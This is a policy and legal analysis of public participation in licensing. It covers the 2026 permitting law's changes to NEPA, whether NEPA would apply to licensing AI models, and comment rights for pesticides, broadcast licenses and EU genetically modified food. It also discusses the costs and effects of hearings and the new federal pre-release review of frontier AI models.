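The House had already tried to narrow NEPA with the SPEED Act, which it passed in December 2025. The Senate later wrote a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), and passed it by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026 (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). The House agreed by 249 to 176 on December 1 (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026), and President Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

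The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the replacement text that the sponsors offered before the vote, gives NEPA a new statement of purpose. Agencies must "consider and inform the public about" the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of their actions. This wording requires agencies to publish information, but it doesn't support a claim that they must also listen to the public. Section 1106 of the substitute deals with the part of NEPA that contains the 2023 request for comments, so the wording of that request may have changed.

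Two other provisions of the substitute would limit the effect of comments that people submit. *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026), a memo by an opponent of the bill, quotes a clause under which agencies need not consider scientific research that becomes public after they announce a review. If the rancher's hydrologist published a study of the spring a month after the notice, Interior could disregard it even if she submitted it before the comment deadline. Bookbinder also reports that courts could no longer cancel a permit because of a flawed review. They could order the agency to correct it, but the permit "shall remain in effect" in the meantime.

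Under the bill, agencies must still prepare the studies and courts can still find them inadequate, so Bookbinder's conclusion that it "effectively repeals" NEPA goes too far. But an opponent who proves that a study was wrong may get a corrected document after the mine has opened. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to senators from scholars of environmental and energy law, lists this among the bill's twelve most harmful provisions, under the heading "No Remedy for a Proven Violation". The scholars also object that the Senate held no hearing on the bill and produced no committee report.

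Supporters wanted a faster and more predictable process. Geman reports that they ranged from oil and gas companies to renewable energy developers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Renewables groups and many Democrats particularly wanted to make permits harder to revoke, because the Trump administration had obstructed renewable projects. Even Earthjustice, an environmental law group that criticized the bill, accepts in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that a faster process could help the country build infrastructure it needs.

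Agencies will now have to rewrite their procedures again. The bill as introduced set a 180-day deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026*. If the final law kept that deadline, it falls on June 1, 2027. Agencies could use the revision to restore comment on drafts or to drop it where they still allow it.

The law may also affect reactor hearings. The substitute's title on nuclear licensing has a section called "Updating Hearing Procedures" and another on uranium enrichment plants. If these sections match the two earlier bills to abolish mandatory hearings, Congress has removed the mandatory hearing from the Atomic Energy Act, along with the on-the-record hearing for enrichment plants.

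### Would approving an AI model trigger NEPA?

No court has decided whether NEPA applies to the approval of an AI model. Suppose Congress required developers to obtain a federal license before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). Granting the license would be a federal decision, and it would involve discretion if officials had to judge whether the model was safe enough. If the statute instead required the agency to approve any model that passed a fixed list of tests, the agency could argue that it had no discretion and that NEPA therefore did not apply.

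The requirement of an effect on the environment is harder to meet. The leading case arose from the accident at Three Mile Island. The plant's other, undamaged reactor was shut down at the time, and its owner wanted to restart it. A local group, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), argued that the NRC first had to study the psychological harm residents would suffer from fear of another accident.

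The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Justice Rehnquist accepted that NEPA covers human health and assumed that the residents' distress could be severe. But he held that NEPA requires "a reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the harm. The residents' distress came from a risk, which he did not consider a physical change because it had not materialized.

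Most of the harms people fear from AI models fail this test because they do not come through air, water or land. Examples include a model deceiving its users, taking over office jobs or helping somebody steal from a bank. Public anxiety about a model resembles the harm that PANE alleged in its unsuccessful case.

Some dangers are physical. A model might help a terrorist release a pathogen, or an AI agent might damage a chemical plant's controls and cause a toxic leak. *PANE* does not exclude these harms by type, but the license would lead to them only through someone's later misuse of the model or the model's own failure.

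Appeals courts have disagreed about a similar chain of events at nuclear sites. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the court in San Francisco held that the NRC could not simply refuse to study the effects of a terrorist attack on a used-fuel storage site in California. Three years later, in a case about renewing a New Jersey reactor's license, the court in Philadelphia relied on *PANE* to hold that an attack was too remote a consequence of the NRC's decision. *Seven County* supports the Philadelphia court's view, since it requires judges to defer to an agency's decision about where to stop its analysis. An AI agency that declined to study misuse under NEPA would probably win, even though it had to consider the same misuse when deciding whether the model was safe.

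Electricity use is a more conventional environmental effect. Data centers need a lot of power, and gas turbines like those in Memphis pollute the air. But the developer in this example has already trained its model, so refusing the license could not undo the pollution from training. A statute that required a license before training would link the license more closely to that pollution.

Running the model for customers would still use electricity after approval. An opponent could argue that this is a direct effect of the licensed activity, much as a locomotive's exhaust is a direct effect of a railroad. The agency would reply that data centers and power plants are separate projects under other regulators, and that a data center denied one model would run another. If the licensing statute let the agency consider only the model's safety, it could add that it had no authority to refuse a license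 because of electricity use. Both *Seven County* opinions would support that last argument, so a court probably would not require the study.

NEPA can apply, however, when a data center itself needs federal permission, for example to build on federal land or fill a wetland. People may then be able to comment on its water supply, noise and power, but they would gain no say over the models it runs.

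Even if NEPA applied to model licenses, the agency could try to create a categorical exclusion for them. If it wrote an EIS instead, it could withhold trade secrets and classified test results from the published version under *Weinberger*.

Other parts of BAAJA could matter more to an AI regulator than its changes to NEPA. According to Earthjustice (2026), the Senate's November amendment appears to set a one-year deadline for decisions on federal authorizations of all kinds that need neither an EIS nor an environmental assessment. A model license would probably fit that description. Earthjustice also reports that section 1401 bars agencies from revoking or altering permits for "projects of all kinds" except in narrow circumstances, such as to prevent immediate, specific and urgent harm. It is unclear whether releasing a model counts as a project. If it does, an agency that learned of a slowly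 developing danger after approval might be unable to withdraw the license, unless Congress wrote an exception into the AI statute.

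## How do licensing laws invite comment when a license is not tied to one place?

Farmers may spray an EPA-approved weedkiller in dozens of states, and nobody can list in advance who will live beside those fields, so the EPA can't choose participants by how close they live, the way the NRC does for reactors. US pesticide law and the European Union's law on genetically modified food therefore let anyone comment. US broadcasting law reserves its strongest right for people with a stake in the license, and in 1966 a court had to decide whether ordinary viewers had such a stake.

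### Pesticides: comment before the evidence

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) bars the sale of any pesticide that EPA has not registered. According to the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, EPA must register a product if, among other things, it will work "without unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". EPA weighs the risks to people and nature against the economic and social benefits. EPA can't refuse a pesticide merely because it is not essential, so a comment that makes only that argument gives the agency no grounds for refusal.

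Section 3(c)(4) requires EPA to publish a notice of an application promptly after receiving it if the product contains a new active ingredient (the chemical that kills the pest) or "would entail a changed use pattern". Federal agencies and "any other interested person" then have 30 days to comment. The requirement doesn't cover a near-copy of a product already on the market.

A beekeeper who wants to know what a new insecticide does to bees can comment on the company's application to sell it from anywhere in the country, but the notice will give her little information. In a typical notice from March 2020, EPA (2020) announced that Syngenta wanted to use the fungicide fludioxonil on broccoli and related vegetables. The notice listed the company's address, the registration numbers, the type of product, the proposed crops and a docket number.

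The public gets the company's test results much later. Under section 3(c)(2)(A), EPA must make these safety data public within 30 days after it registers the pesticide, and even then someone has to request them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability of material in support of registration*. If EPA did only what FIFRA requires, the beekeeper would have to comment on the danger to bees months before she could read the bee studies.

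EPA has partly closed this gap voluntarily. EPA's *Pesticide Registration* describes a policy, announced in October 2009, under which the agency takes comments a second time after it finishes its risk assessments and drafts a decision. The policy covers new active ingredients, the first food, outdoor or residential use of an ingredient, and other applications of significant interest. EPA responds to the substantive comments and revises its documents where necessary.

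The second round of comment originally lasted 30 days. EPA's *Public Participation Process for Registration Actions* now allows 15 days in some cases, such as for ingredients that are low-risk or have drawn no substantive comments before. EPA describes the second round as "not mandated by law", so it could shorten the round further or end it without asking Congress.

FIFRA protects trade secrets mainly through section 10. Once a pesticide is registered, the public can see the results of tests on its health and environmental effects, but manufacturing processes and, ordinarily, inert ingredients stay secret. Anyone who wants to see the test data must first affirm that they are not acting for a pesticide company with business abroad, which might use the studies to win approval in another country. EPA checks every document for confidential business information before posting it. A company must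 mark that information when it submits the required data, or EPA may publish it.

### The weedkiller that EPA approved four times

In 2016, after taking comments, EPA let farmers spray the weedkiller dicamba over growing soybeans and cotton engineered to survive it. Dicamba evaporates easily and drifts, and it damaged millions of acres of other people's crops and plants. In June 2020, the federal appeals court in San Francisco threw out the approvals because substantial evidence did not support them. On October 27, EPA approved the same use again for five years without giving notice or taking comments. It argued that the use wasn't new because one dicamba product, Tavium, was still registered for those crops.

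The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona rejected that argument in *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). EPA had registered Tavium because it was substantially similar to products whose approvals were no longer in force, so spraying dicamba over crops was once again a new use. EPA could not fix the error by taking comments afterward, because an agency is less likely to change its mind once it has publicly committed to a decision. The court canceled all three registrations. DTN's farm-news report *Court Vacates Dicamba Registrations* (2024) quotes the court's finding that EPA had denied people their "statutory right to meaningfully weigh in".

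Commenting on a pesticide registration can also allow a person to challenge it in court. FIFRA lets a party to the proceedings go directly to a federal appeals court if EPA issued the registration "following a public hearing". Courts count the written comment period as that hearing if EPA announced it. A person can therefore become a party by submitting a written comment, which is not enough in an NRC licensing case.

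FIFRA does not expressly require EPA to answer comments. But according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, a federal court in New York concluded in 2009 that FIFRA's comment provisions do not differ from the APA's. If that is right, EPA must address the significant points that commenters raise.

EPA took comments on its next attempt to approve dicamba. The July 2025 proposal banned spraying from aircraft and required a 240-foot downwind buffer, according to DTN's *EPA Comment Period Opens on OTT Dicamba* (2025). The approval would have lasted at least 15 years. EPA (2026) reported receiving "thousands of comments," and its final approval, issued February 6, 2026, covers only two growing seasons. The National Agricultural Law Center calls the shorter term a departure from the proposal and counts this approval as EPA's fourth for the practice since 2016.

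It is hard to tell how much the comments influenced the final decision. EPA had asked Bayer, one of the manufacturers, which restrictions it preferred, according to records in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Documents* (2026). Bayer answered in May 2025, two months before the public saw a proposal, and the final restrictions closely resembled its choices. The Center has repeatedly sued EPA over dicamba, but its account draws on the government's own documents. The rules for a trial-type hearing would in effect forbid such consultations, but Section 3(c)(4) does not.

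The approval went back to court. Environmental groups challenged it as too lenient, while the American Soybean Association (2026) challenged some of its conditions as too strict. The Association described the comment process as a public hearing and itself as a party.

### Broadcasting: a petition that can force a hearing

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may grant or renew a broadcasting license only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest. Under section 309(d) of the Communications Act, a "party in interest" may petition the FCC to deny the application. The petition must make specific allegations of fact, backed by a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of them. The allegations, if true, must show that granting the license would be "prima facie inconsistent" with the public interest.

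A viewer does not meet this test just by writing that a station is biased, but she may meet it if she records a week of its programs, lists who appeared and swears to the list. The FCC then compares her facts with the station's answer and the rest of the file. If no real dispute remains and the FCC finds that the license serves the public interest, it may grant the license without a hearing, but it must give reasons that resolve every substantial issue in the petition.

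Otherwise, section 309(e), as Congress enacted it in 1964, requires the FCC to hold a hearing if "a substantial and material question of fact is presented", or if it is "for any reason" unable to make the public-interest finding. The FCC must also specify the issues in detail. The second ground helps a petitioner whose facts nobody disputes, since the FCC can't avoid a hearing by accepting her account and ignoring its implications.

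The Act does not define a "party in interest". Until 1966 the FCC gave that status only to those who would suffer economic harm or electrical interference with their own signal. One electronics manufacturer qualified because it competed with a station's owner in selling appliances, but the station's viewers did not qualify.

### The viewers of WLBT

Almost 45% of the people in the main viewing area of WLBT, a television station serving Jackson, Mississippi, were Black. In *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., recounted complaints about the station going back to 1955. That year, WLBT allegedly cut off a national program on race relations featuring an NAACP lawyer and put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble".

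When WLBT applied to renew its license in 1964, a national church's communications office petitioned the FCC to refuse, joined by a local congregation and two Mississippi civil rights leaders. They had monitored a typical week of programs and submitted the details. The FCC conceded that "serious issues" existed but held that the petitioners had no greater interest than any other member of the public. It renewed the license without a hearing, for one year instead of three, on condition that the station stop discriminating.

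Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, reversed that decision. He reasoned that the FCC could not monitor thousands of stations and that viewers might be the only people willing to object. A rival station might stay silent because it preferred a weak competitor or hoped others would not object when its own license came up for renewal. Burger also noted that the FCC had hardly reacted to nine years of complaints and might well have renewed the license routinely without the petition.

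The FCC feared that a "host of parties" would clog its proceedings. Burger answered that the FCC did not have to admit every viewer. It could choose a limited number of "responsible representatives" with roots in the community, such as churches, unions and civic associations, and combine overlapping petitions. He also expected the cost of taking part to keep numbers down. He was probably right, but cost also keeps out groups with good evidence and no money. The WLBT petitioners had spent a good deal.

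Burger then ruled that section 309(e) required a hearing. The FCC said no factual dispute remained because it had accepted the petitioners' allegations. But a station with the record they alleged could not meet the public-interest test, and the FCC had only a "pious hope" that WLBT, which denied any wrongdoing, would improve.

On remand, the FCC admitted the petitioners and held an evidentiary hearing on issues including whether WLBT had given conflicting views a fair chance. It renewed the license again in 1968. The following year, on the viewers' second appeal and five years into their challenge, the appeals court canceled the renewal. Burger described the agency's handling of the case as "beyond repair".

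### Modified food: comment after the scientists

A company that wants to sell genetically modified food in the European Union (EU) needs an authorization under *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003). It applies through a national authority, which passes the file to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food. EFSA assesses the risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts the final decision and puts it to a committee of national governments.

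The public can comment after EFSA gives its opinion and before the Commission decides. Under Article 6, reproduced in *Genetically Modified Food* (2007), the opinion must describe EFSA's assessment and state its reasons and the information behind them. EFSA publishes the opinion without the confidential parts, and "the public may make comments to the Commission" within 30 days. The article does not require commenters to have a personal stake or be EU citizens.

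Nobody used this right when the authorization for H7-1, a sugar beet engineered to survive a weedkiller, was due for renewal. EFSA published its opinion on November 16, 2017, and the European Commission closed the comment period on December 16 and recorded "No public comments received". National governments could also object, but they did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the authorization in August 2018. One consultation without comments proves little about others, but publishing a technical opinion on a renewal is evidently not enough by itself to attract comments.

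The public sometimes gets a second chance to comment. For example, the European Commission has invited comments on a new publication of EFSA's opinion on soy leghemoglobin, a protein from genetically modified yeast, according to its *Submit your comments related to the following products*.

Since March 2021, under a later transparency law, EFSA has published the studies in a valid application early in its review and asked whether anyone knows of other relevant data. A company can ask EFSA to withhold manufacturing processes and most DNA sequences, but it must show that publication would significantly harm its interests.

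The regulation does not require the Commission to answer the comments. The Commission must explain its draft decision only if the decision differs from EFSA's opinion, so a scientist who disputes that opinion has no right to learn why the Commission followed it.

### How the three compare

| | Pesticides (US) | Broadcasting (US) | Modified food (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | Anyone | Parties in interest, including responsible representatives of the audience | Anyone |
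| What they can read first | A short notice; for major applications, EPA also offers its risk assessments and draft decision | The application and, at renewal, the station's record on air | EFSA's opinion and, since 2021, the non-confidential studies |
| Does the expert finding come first? | Not under the statute, but it does in EPA's voluntary second round | There is no separate expert finding | Yes, for comments to the Commission |
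| What the agency owes in reply | Nothing express in the statute; EPA's policy is to answer substantive comments | Reasons on every substantial issue, or a hearing | No answer to commenters |

The EU has the best sequence because commenters can check a finished assessment for mistakes, but their comments go to the Commission after EFSA's scientists have completed their opinion. US pesticide commenters write at a better time to influence the scientists but have much less information to respond to. The FCC petition is the hardest of the three to file. Like a Title V petition, it obliges the agency to rule on a specific objection, and it can also lead to a hearing.

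WLBT's viewers could give the FCC the specific facts it demanded because they saw the station's programs every evening. Burger thought public participation was especially important at renewal because people have by then seen how the license holder behaves, which they usually cannot do before a first license. The beekeeper has no experience of an insecticide that is not yet on sale, so she depends on tests that the applicant ran. People who use an AI model after its release could document its failures, much as the viewers documented WLBT's programs, but before the release they would also depend on the applicant's tests.

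## Does public participation change decisions, and what does it cost?

The television station WLBT lost its license after its viewers objected, but few challenges end that way. More often, participants win an extra inspection or a new condition, and the applicant still gets its license. Hearings cost little compared with a large project. Delay can cost much more, but critics often blame hearings for months that the agency's technical review would have taken anyway.

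### What a reactor hearing costs each side

The most detailed cost figures come from the NRC, which had to estimate the effects of its new hearing deadlines. In its March 2026 proposal, the NRC predicted that through 2030, about 15 licensing cases a year would draw a hearing request. It expected up to nine applications for new reactors each year and 18 for license renewals over the whole period. In the previous 20 years, it had granted hearing requests in 60% of the cases that drew one, so it assumed it would grant them in nine cases a year. It assumed five of those would reach an evidentiary hearing and the other four would end earlier.

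How often opponents challenge a nuclear license depends on its type. They asked for hearings on nearly all the early site permits and combined licenses for large reactors, and they often contest license renewals, but they rarely challenge amendments. Four of the eight combined licenses that the NRC had granted for large reactors went through an evidentiary hearing.

The 60% figure makes a challenge look easier than it is. One admitted contention is enough for a hearing, and the NRC acknowledges that boards reject most contentions. An admitted contention may also fail. When the power company Exelon wanted to reserve a reactor site at Clinton, Illinois, for 20 years, a coalition got one contention admitted, on clean energy alternatives. Public Citizen, a consumer group in the coalition, was "dismayed" that the board would not hear its objections on waste, safety and security. The board later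 dismissed the coalition's case, and a court upheld the dismissal, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Facility siting*.

The table shows the NRC's estimates for an average case under the old rules. The last column multiplies the hours by the hourly rate.

| Participant | Hours per case | Hourly rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3,925 | $459 | $1.80 million |
| Challengers | 1,950 | $296 | $0.58 million |
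| NRC staff, as a party | 4,150 | $158 | $0.66 million |
| Licensing board and appeals staff | 4,700 | $158 | $0.74 million |
| Total | 14,725 | | $3.78 million |

These numbers are rough. The NRC had limited data on its own staff's hours and none on what applicants or challengers spend. It assumed that applicants work almost as many hours as its staff and challengers half as many as applicants. The averages also combine requests that a board rejects within months with cases that reach an evidentiary hearing, which must cost far more.

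Even if the NRC's estimate is several times too low, hearings are a minor expense for a large reactor. The two new reactors at Vogtle cost more than $30 billion, and $1.8 million is less than 0.01% of that. The same amount matters more to a company that wants to build a very small reactor, and $580,000 is a very large sum for most local groups.

The NRC expects its November 2026 rule to cut combined spending from $59.9 million a year to $46.5 million, according to Gayed. Applicants would receive about half the savings. Their hours would fall to 3,025 per case, compared with 3,300 under the March proposal. Part of that difference probably comes from dropping the plan to make both sides present more evidence at the start. The NRC had warned that under that plan, applicants would spend more time answering contentions that boards would later reject.

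The March analysis counts only labor, not the months an applicant waits for a license or the errors a challenger might catch. It supports the claim that shorter hearings use fewer hours of labor, but it can't show whether hearings are worth having.

### Who pays for the challenger?

A regulated utility can often recover its legal costs from its customers, while a challenger usually has to raise the money. In the 1970s, challengers asked agencies to pay. The Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could use its budget to help people who could not otherwise afford to participate and whose participation was essential to a decision. The agency decided not to, according to *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings*, a note in Environmental Law Reporter from that decade.

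A county planning board and others in New York fought a high-voltage power line and wanted their expenses, expert witnesses and lawyers paid for. A federal appeals court refused to make either the utility or the licensing agency pay, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*, from the 1970s. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission $1 million to fund people whose views would otherwise go unrepresented, but that money was for rulemaking. Since 1992, Congress has barred the NRC from spending its appropriations on challengers' costs.

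In 1971, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that agencies admit people who could speak for interests the existing parties did not represent, and that they reduce expenses such as copying and transcripts. The internet has since eliminated most copying costs, but participants who hire hydrologists and lawyers still pay them by the hour.

### Problems that challengers brought to light

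The best-known official defense of reactor hearings comes from a 1974 decision on the River Bend plant in Louisiana. The Atomic Energy Commission's appeal board wrote that public participation could help its work and "on frequent occasions demonstrably has done so". It added that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined. The appeal board's members had read many case records, so their view deserves some weight. But they didn't count the cases or show that raising these issues made a plant safer.

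The most dramatic example came ten years later at Byron, a new plant near Rockford, Illinois. The Rockford League of Women Voters and an antinuclear alliance called DAARE/SAFE opposed Commonwealth Edison's application for an operating license. After hearings in 1983, the licensing board refused the license on January 13, 1984. According to a proposed decision in the files of the NRC (1984), the board sided with the company on seven of the eight disputed issues but found that the company had not met its burden of proof on the eighth, quality assurance. Quality assurance is the system of checks meant to show that contractors built the plant as designed.

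The company appealed, and the NRC appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, much of it about the company's reinspection of its contractors' work. This time the licensing board was satisfied and authorized the license on October 16, according to the *Intervenors' Supplemental Brief on Appeal* by Rockford League of Women Voters and DAARE/SAFE. The NRC let the company load fuel 15 days later.

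In a transcript kept by the NRC, the League says that its lawyer, working with limited resources, exposed serious deficiencies that "would not have been litigated otherwise". That last claim is almost certainly true, because an operating license needed a hearing only if somebody asked for one. But NRC inspectors had questioned the qualifications of the contractors' quality inspectors in 1982, so the agency already knew about part of the problem. The final decision also went in the company's favor. The Byron case shows that two local groups could make a utility prove in public that it had built its plant properly, but it doesn't prove that a hearing prevented an accident.

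The challengers at Comanche Peak in Texas had a more lasting effect. A small group called Citizens Association for Sound Energy, with help from engineers who had worked at the plant, disputed the design of the plant's pipe supports. In December 1983 the licensing board found that the company building the plant had not shown that its design checks were adequate. The company then spent years reviewing and modifying the plant. In 1988 it settled with the group, reimbursed the group's expenses and gave it a continuing role in overseeing the work. The plant began operating in 1990. The challenge led to real repairs, though whistleblowers and NRC inspectors also deserve some of the credit, and the delay was very expensive.

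These are all old cases about plants under construction, and people remember them because the challengers won something. They show that outsiders can find problems that matter, but not how often this happens. Nobody can observe the errors that applicants correct in advance because they expect a challenge.

### How much of the delay comes from hearings?

People in the industry have complained about slow hearings for decades. The NRC acknowledged in its announcement of the November rule (reprinted by Newsroom America) that previous hearings "often took years". The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) objects to "protracted litigation over issues with limited material impact" on safety, health or the environment. When an appeals court strengthened the right to a hearing in the *Sholly* case, Environmental Law Reporter (1981) expected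 the decision to worsen a "licensing logjam". The NRC also found from its nuclear materials cases that formal procedures were rarely essential to a good record.

A good way to measure the delay a hearing causes is to count how long a license waits after the staff is ready to approve it. The length of the hearing case is a poor measure because evidentiary hearings used to begin only after the staff finished its technical review. A three-year review therefore meant a case of more than three years, even if the witnesses testified for only two days.

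By this measure, the challengers at Vogtle caused little delay. Five groups asked for a hearing in November 2008. The staff finished its safety evaluation in August 2011, and the commissioners approved the licenses in February 2012. Those last six months included the mandatory hearing, which would have taken place even without a challenge. The litigation may also have taken up some of the staff's time before August 2011, but the technical review clearly accounts for most of the wait. The construction delay that followed was much longer, at about seven years.

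A contested hearing that began only after the review could add more than nine months on average. Nuclear News' *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026) reports that some cases ran well past the 12 months that President Trump's order now allows for many licenses. Earlier steps caused less delay, since boards took about three and a half months on average to rule on a new contention and the staff could keep working in the meantime.

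Hearings delayed some licenses, as critics say, but much of that delay came from the NRC's choice to hold the hearing last. The November rule largely ends that practice, and Morgan Lewis expects "greater schedule certainty" as a result.

Several causes of delay overlapped at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1978), the utility applied for construction permits in March 1973, and a divided licensing board granted them in June 1976, after two years with evidentiary hearings. The NRC then temporarily suspended the permits because of EPA decisions. The utility finished the first reactor in 1986 but could not run it at full power until 1990, mainly because Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation. The reactor's owner went bankrupt in the meantime. Opponents fought the evacuation plan in hearings, but the utility would have needed a workable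 plan even without hearings, because it was a safety requirement.

Environmental reviews under NEPA raise the same question, and there is better data on them. In 2018 the Council on Environmental Quality published the timing of more than 1,100 environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2017, which took four and a half years on average. Agencies used about 58% of the time to get from the first notice to the draft, 32% to get from the draft to the final statement, and 9% to reach a decision. The middle stage includes taking and answering comments on the draft, along with any remaining analysis. Eliminating comment on drafts could therefore save some months, but more than half of the time had passed before the public saw a draft.

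The US Forest Service has kept unusually good records of its reviews. John Ruple, Jamie Pleune and Erik Heiny studied about 41,000 of its decisions in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (2022) and traced many delays to causes outside the NEPA process, such as a shortage of experienced staff, unstable budgets and applicants who were slow to supply information.

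Lawsuits can prolong the uncertainty after an environmental review ends. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (Chiappa et al., 2024) examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal, and agencies won about 80% of the cases. Many projects go ahead while the case is pending, so not all of that time is delay. The study also leaves out disputes that ended in a lower court or a settlement. But it supports the complaint that opponents can keep a project in doubt for years with a case they will probably lose.

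Delay sometimes hurts the people challenging a permit rather than the applicant. EPA has often missed its 60-day deadline for ruling on petitions against Clean Air Act operating permits. Groups have repeatedly had to sue to get a ruling, and EPA has settled many of those suits by promising to rule by a set date. Meanwhile, a plant that already has its permit can keep running.

### What written comments change

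Comments cost much less than hearings and can still affect a decision. *Quantifying the Substantive Influence of Public Comment on United States Federal Environmental Decisions Under NEPA* (Stava et al., 2025) examined 108 environmental impact statements and found that comments had led to substantive changes in more than half. Those changes were not necessarily improvements, and full impact statements cover only the largest projects, where an agency has the most reason to listen.

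The number of comments seems to matter less than their content and how committed the agency already is. The Council on Environmental Quality changed nothing in its NEPA rule despite the mass of form letters. Gayed reports that the NRC received only 33 unique submissions on its hearing rule, yet it dropped two of its main proposals. The Council was acting on a presidential order, while the NRC could still choose how to meet its deadlines. Both cases involved general rules, so they are only loosely comparable with licenses. The decision on the Memphis turbines fits the pattern, since the county believed that the application met the legal requirements and approved it despite the comments.

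A precise objection is therefore usually more effective than a large campaign at changing a permit, which favors people with expert help. A campaign can still persuade officials to hold an optional hearing, as one did in Memphis, or persuade elected politicians to change the law.

### Who turns up to speak?

Critics also argue that the people who take part don't represent everyone else. The best evidence comes from local permits for housing. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick collected the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. The minutes named the speakers, so the researchers could match them with voter records and compare them with their neighbors.

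About 63% of the speakers opposed the housing project under discussion, and only about 15% supported it. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, homeowners and longtime residents. Yet in 2010, a clear majority of Massachusetts voters rejected the repeal of a law that makes affordable housing easier to build. People can support such housing in general and still oppose a particular building next door, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the meetings gave officials a distorted picture of local opinion.

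One reason is that a new apartment building has obvious drawbacks for the people next door, while its future tenants may not yet know they will want to live there. The same imbalance exists in licensing. A farmer near a proposed reactor knows it could affect her, but a family that would benefit from cheaper or cleaner electricity has little reason to spend an evening at a hearing.

How much unrepresentative participation matters depends on how officials use the testimony. If a town board decides by the number of objectors, unrepresentative speakers can block housing that most residents want. A reactor licensing board has to decide whether the flood calculation is correct, and the farmer's age and home ownership have no bearing on that. The Massachusetts study is therefore a good argument against letting the number of objectors decide a license, but a weaker one against hearing their evidence.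 Unrepresentative participation can still skew which problems an agency looks for.

### The dispute over procedure

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes a broader case against procedural requirements in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He argues that American lawyers tend to assume more procedure makes agencies more legitimate and less likely to serve the industries they regulate. He thinks it often has the opposite effect, because well-funded companies make the best use of every extra step and an agency that takes years to act loses public trust by failing at its job.

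The NRC's estimates give some support to the point about money. It estimates that in an average case the applicant spends about three times as much as its challengers, and that lawyers account for half of the applicant's hours but only a quarter of the challengers'. Several of the court cases about the meaning of "hearing" also came from companies that wanted a trial to fight a regulator.

But Bagley is writing about administrative law in general, and delay works differently in licensing. A company that opposes a safety rule benefits from every month the rule is delayed. When the law forbids an activity until the agency approves it, delay hurts the company and protects the public from the risk. It also withholds the benefits, which is a serious loss if the product is a new drug or a source of clean power. Once a company holds a license, delay favors it again, because it can usually keep operating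 while its renewal is pending.

Defenders of participation reply that outsiders watch the agency as well as the applicant. An agency that talks mainly to applicants can come to share their assumptions without anyone acting dishonestly. The FCC's handling of WLBT and the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy about the reactor near Detroit make this danger credible, but two cases can't establish how common it is. The Detroit case also suggests that the right to see documents may matter as much as the right to speak.

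The evidence on legitimacy is mixed. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) that participation usually improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions when agencies do it well, but can make things worse when they do it badly. The panel attributed much of the difference to whether the agency involved people early, had a clear purpose and was committed to using what it learned.

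Critics and defenders might agree more easily on a cheaper form of participation that still requires the agency to respond. The NRC raised one in March 2026, when it asked whether to replace contentions with comments, but its final rule kept contentions. Under the alternative, people would still have had to show a personal stake, but they could have commented on the proposed license and received a decision on their comments without meeting the contention standard. A farmer challenging a license would have saved much of what she spends on lawyers but lost the chance to test the company's evidence at a hearing. The NRC would have had to respond to many objections that boards now reject at the outset.

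## Do current AI rules and bills give the public a say on individual models?

The US government reviews some frontier AI models before release, and in June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two of them. It gave the public no chance to comment in either process, and it has not published the framework for its reviews. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, listed basic facts that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Officials then declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A bill now in the House would make developers publish more about each model but would give only the developer a hearing.

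### The voluntary review

President Trump ordered the review in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or help with cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which the government helps select. This limited release may come well before the public release.

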